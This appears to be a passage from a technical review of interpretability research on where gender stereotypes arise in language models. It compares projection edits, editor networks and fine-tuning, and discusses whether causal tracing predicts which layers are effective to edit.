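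$$W_{\text{new}} = \big(I - B(B^{\mathsf T}B)^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}\big)\,W$$

For a single direction $g$ of length 1, this simplifies to $(I - gg^{\mathsf T})W$. If the layer used to output $(3, 4)$ and $g$ is $(1, 0)$, it now outputs $(0, 4)$. No input can make the layer write along $g$ any more, so the edit affects every word, including words the researchers didn't use to construct it.

They measured the result with the regression from their tracing study, where $a_s$ is the influence of stereotypical gender on the gap between "he" and "she" and $a_f$ is the influence of factual gender.

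| Model | $a_s$ before | $a_s$ after | $a_f$ before | $a_f$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 | −0.005 | 0.320 | 0.038 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.270 | 0.148 | 0.351 | 0.222 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.265 | 0.105 | 0.343 | 0.172 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 | 0.185 | 0.316 | 0.251 |

In the 7B model, the edit removed the influence of stereotypes, but it also removed 88% of the influence of factual gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues had tried to prevent this by choosing layers that seemed to carry less factual gender and by leaving words with factual gender out of the editing data. In the larger models, both coefficients also fell by similar proportions, for example by 45% and 37% in the 13B model.

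In one of their examples, the edit reduced the probability of "he" after "The boy stayed up because" from 54% to 9%, and the most likely next word became "of". "She" isn't among the five most likely words after the edit, so its probability is at most 7%. If it were 1%, "he" would still be nine times as likely. The regression uses differences between probabilities, not their ratio, so the fall in $a_f$ may partly reflect a lower probability of pronouns in general.

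Limisiewicz and colleagues chose the directions for their connection with pronoun output, so removing them should weaken "he" wherever "male" came from. The edit's success therefore doesn't mean that stereotypes originate in layers 21 to 29. But the projection leaves in place what attention and lower layers have already written at the last token, so the large drop in the 7B model suggests that its late MLP layers contributed much of the final preference. They could have amplified an early "male" feature or computed the pronoun directly from "lifeguard".

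Limisiewicz and colleagues also tried the factual editing technique that Cai and colleagues adapted, in the same late layers of LLaMA-7B. It lowered $a_s$ only from 0.235 to 0.209. From this result alone, they might have concluded that these layers hardly matter. They suspect that the technique changes only the specific keys used in the edit, and most of their test occupations with stereotyped gender were not used in it. The best layer for an edit can therefore depend on the editing method.

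### Editor networks in the first and last blocks

Xu and colleagues train small editor networks to change the language model's weights, a method they call BIASEDIT. They compute the gradient of a debiasing loss with respect to an MLP's last matrix, using the same kind of sentence pair as in their tracing, such as the one that describes girls as "soft" or "determined". An editor network takes this gradient as input and produces a change to add to the matrix. The language model stays frozen while they train the editor networks.

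If $Q$ is the edited model's distribution and $Q_0$ the original's, the two parts of the loss are

$$L_d = D_{\text{KL}}\big(Q(x_{\text{stereo}})\,\|\,Q(x_{\text{anti}})\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(Q(x_{\text{anti}})\,\|\,Q(x_{\text{stereo}})\big)$$

$$L_r = D_{\text{KL}}\big(Q_0(x_{\text{meaningless}})\,\|\,Q(x_{\text{meaningless}})\big)$$

The debiasing loss $L_d$ falls as the model treats the two sentences more alike. The retention loss $L_r$ penalises changes on sentences such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys". The total loss is $L_d + \lambda L_r$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retention loss.

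Xu and colleagues measured bias as the share of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, with 50% as the goal. They measured damage by how often the model ranks a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one. In GPT-2 medium, the gender edit lowered this second score by 8.8 percentage points with the retention loss and by 52.4 without it.

Their own tracing in GPT-2 medium had pointed to MLP layers 0 to 5. However, editing the last three blocks (a block is one layer's attention and MLP) did less damage than editing the first three, especially in Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. For their main results, they edited the last three blocks of GPT-2 medium and Mistral, the last two of LLaMA-3 and the second-to-last of Gemma-2B. In LLaMA-3, the share of stereotyped choices on gender fell from 72.3% to 49.2%, but the meaningful-sentence score also fell by 13.4 points, which is considerable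 for a method they describe as having little to no impact on language modelling.

Xu and colleagues suggest that changes to early blocks do more harm because every later block processes the result. If so, the comparison shows which edits are safe, but not where the stereotype begins. It also isn't a very good test of the site their tracing identified, because the effect in GPT-2 medium peaked at layer 5, outside the first three blocks, and they didn't publish a trace for Mistral or LLaMA-3.

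They also replaced the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped words with synonyms to test whether the edit applied to the meaning and not just to particular words. On these sentences, the unedited models chose the gender stereotype only 45% to 53% of the time, so there was little measured bias to remove. In Mistral, the edit raised the share from 48.2% to 58.2%, further from the goal of 50%. The balanced score on the original test may depend on its exact wording.

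### Fine-tuning on sentences with swapped gender

Prakash and Lee compared fine-tuning early MLP layers, where the stereotype supposedly originates, with fine-tuning the attention heads that spread it. They used 18,380 sentences with the gendered words swapped, so that "He had no passion about anything" became "She had no passion about anything". For the attention heads, they chose the 100 that appeared most often among the top 90 for individual prompts.

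The scores below are for profession prompts.

| Model | Original | Early MLP layers trained | Attention trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Prakash and Lee define the score as the share of samples in which the model prefers the *anti*-stereotypical sentence. By that definition, the original LLaMA-3-8B would never prefer a stereotype, which contradicts the rest of their study. The table makes sense only if the score is the share of samples in which the model prefers the stereotypical sentence, so a lower score means it prefers the stereotype less often.

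On that reading, LLaMA-3-8B's results are a problem for the early-layer account. Patching early MLP outputs had reversed the pronoun in 75% of its prompts, but training early MLP layers reversed it in almost none. Both kinds of training worked equally well on Mistral.

Training can fail for reasons unrelated to where a stereotype originates, though. LLaMA-2-7B barely responded to either kind of training, although patching its attention layers had reversed up to 85% of prompts. The swapped sentences also don't have to mention occupations, so a model can learn from them that "she" is as likely as "he" to have no passion about anything without unlearning a link between "doctor" and "male".

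The score could also miss a partial success. If training halved the logit difference on every prompt, the model would still prefer the same pronoun each time and would still score 1.00. Conversely, a model could reach 0.65 by becoming more likely to write "she" after any profession. If the benchmark uses the same 825 prompts as the patching experiments, a model would score 0.65 if it kept "she" after every female profession and switched to "she" after about half of the male ones. Reporting the average logit difference separately for male and female professions would show either pattern.

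The parameter counts suggest that the comparison involved more than four MLP layers and 100 heads. Prakash and Lee say that they trained MLP layers 1 to 4 and list 880 million trained parameters for LLaMA-3-8B. An MLP layer in this model has about 176 million, so the total matches five layers. For attention they list 964 million, which matches 23 of the model's 32 attention layers, while 100 heads have at most about 210 million. Unless they blocked updates to the other heads, they trained most of the model's attention, and we can learn little about the selected heads from the 0.65.

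Prakash and Lee conclude only that fine-tuning on a small dataset may not be the best approach and that the experiment mainly helps to build intuition.

### Whether tracing predicts where to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this directly for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the causal tracing effect of the MLP outputs around a given layer. They then edited the MLP matrix in that layer to make the model give a false answer, and measured the edit's success as a share of the largest possible increase in that answer's probability.

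Tracing seems to be a poor guide to where to edit a fact. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of overwriting it there was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Part of this result may be a ceiling effect, since the edits scored above 96% on average in every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, which is closer to removing a stereotype. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation, and that was when they edited the model to produce the right answer from a noised input, a task that closely resembles tracing.

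They suggest that a change in one layer can override information that builds up in others. They interpret tracing as showing where a model carries information as it processes a prompt, and editing as showing where a change can alter the output. They still consider tracing useful for other purposes. For example, it had drawn attention to the last token of the subject, and editing there does work better on average.

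Early to middle layers have the largest tracing effects on average and are also good places to edit on average, but this match doesn't hold for individual facts. Cai and colleagues compared only averages, which can hide the difference. A stricter test would trace each occupation separately. If the effect peaked in layer 4 for "nurse" and layer 14 for "librarian", editing layer 4 should work better for "nurse" and layer 14 for "librarian". Among recent studies of stereotypes, Xu and colleagues' comparison of blocks comes closest to this test, but it doesn't match tracing and editing for individual examples either.

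Later work on facts gives mixed evidence on whether tracing identifies the layers where edits work best. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had already declined. Two other localisation methods agreed with tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream is unlikely to be a fault of tracing alone.

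A more serious objection comes from *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, in which Wang and Veitch (2025) conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour. They developed a way to find the best possible edit to a model's internal representations at a given location. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could be as effective as aligning the full model. Their objection applies directly to LSDM, DAMA and BIASEDIT, which all search for changes that produce the desired output.

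### An edit that would test the origin

Success on one word is weak evidence, but an edit's effects on other words can be more informative. Suppose an early layer adds some amount of "male" at each word, and a late layer turns each unit of it into one point of preference for "he". The numbers below are invented logit differences between "he" and "she".

| Edit (invented numbers) | doctor | pilot | brother |
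|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Remove "male" from the early output for "doctor" | 0.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Stop the late layer from using "male" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Add a constant preference for "she" | 0.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

Every edit balances the pronouns for "doctor", although "male" comes from the early layer in each case. The edits differ only in their results for "pilot" and "brother". DAMA's effect on the 7B model resembles the third row of the table. Cai and colleagues didn't test words like "brother" separately, so their results can't be placed in the table.

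A better test of derivation would choose the edit without looking at the pronoun it produces. Researchers could turn the patch along a gender direction from words like "brother" and "sister" into such an edit. With $g$ as that direction, scaled to length 1, they would remove only that component from the early MLP values for occupations. In LSDM's formula, the target values would then be $V^* = (I - gg^{\mathsf T})W_0E$, and the change to the matrix would be

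$$\Delta = -gg^{\mathsf T}W_0E\,E^{\mathsf T}(EE^{\mathsf T} + PP^{\mathsf T})^{-1}$$

$P$ would include the keys for "brother" and "sister", so that the edit preserves their values. If early MLP layers add the same "male" feature to "doctor" as to "brother", this edit should reduce the preference for "he" after "doctor" to the level of a neutral occupation and leave the preference after "brother" unchanged. Removing random directions of equal size, or making the same edit in later layers, would serve as controls.

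If the model still preferred "he" after the edit, the researchers would first have to check that the edit had removed the gender component from the early MLP layers' outputs for "doctor". If it had, those layers would not be deriving the stereotype through that component.
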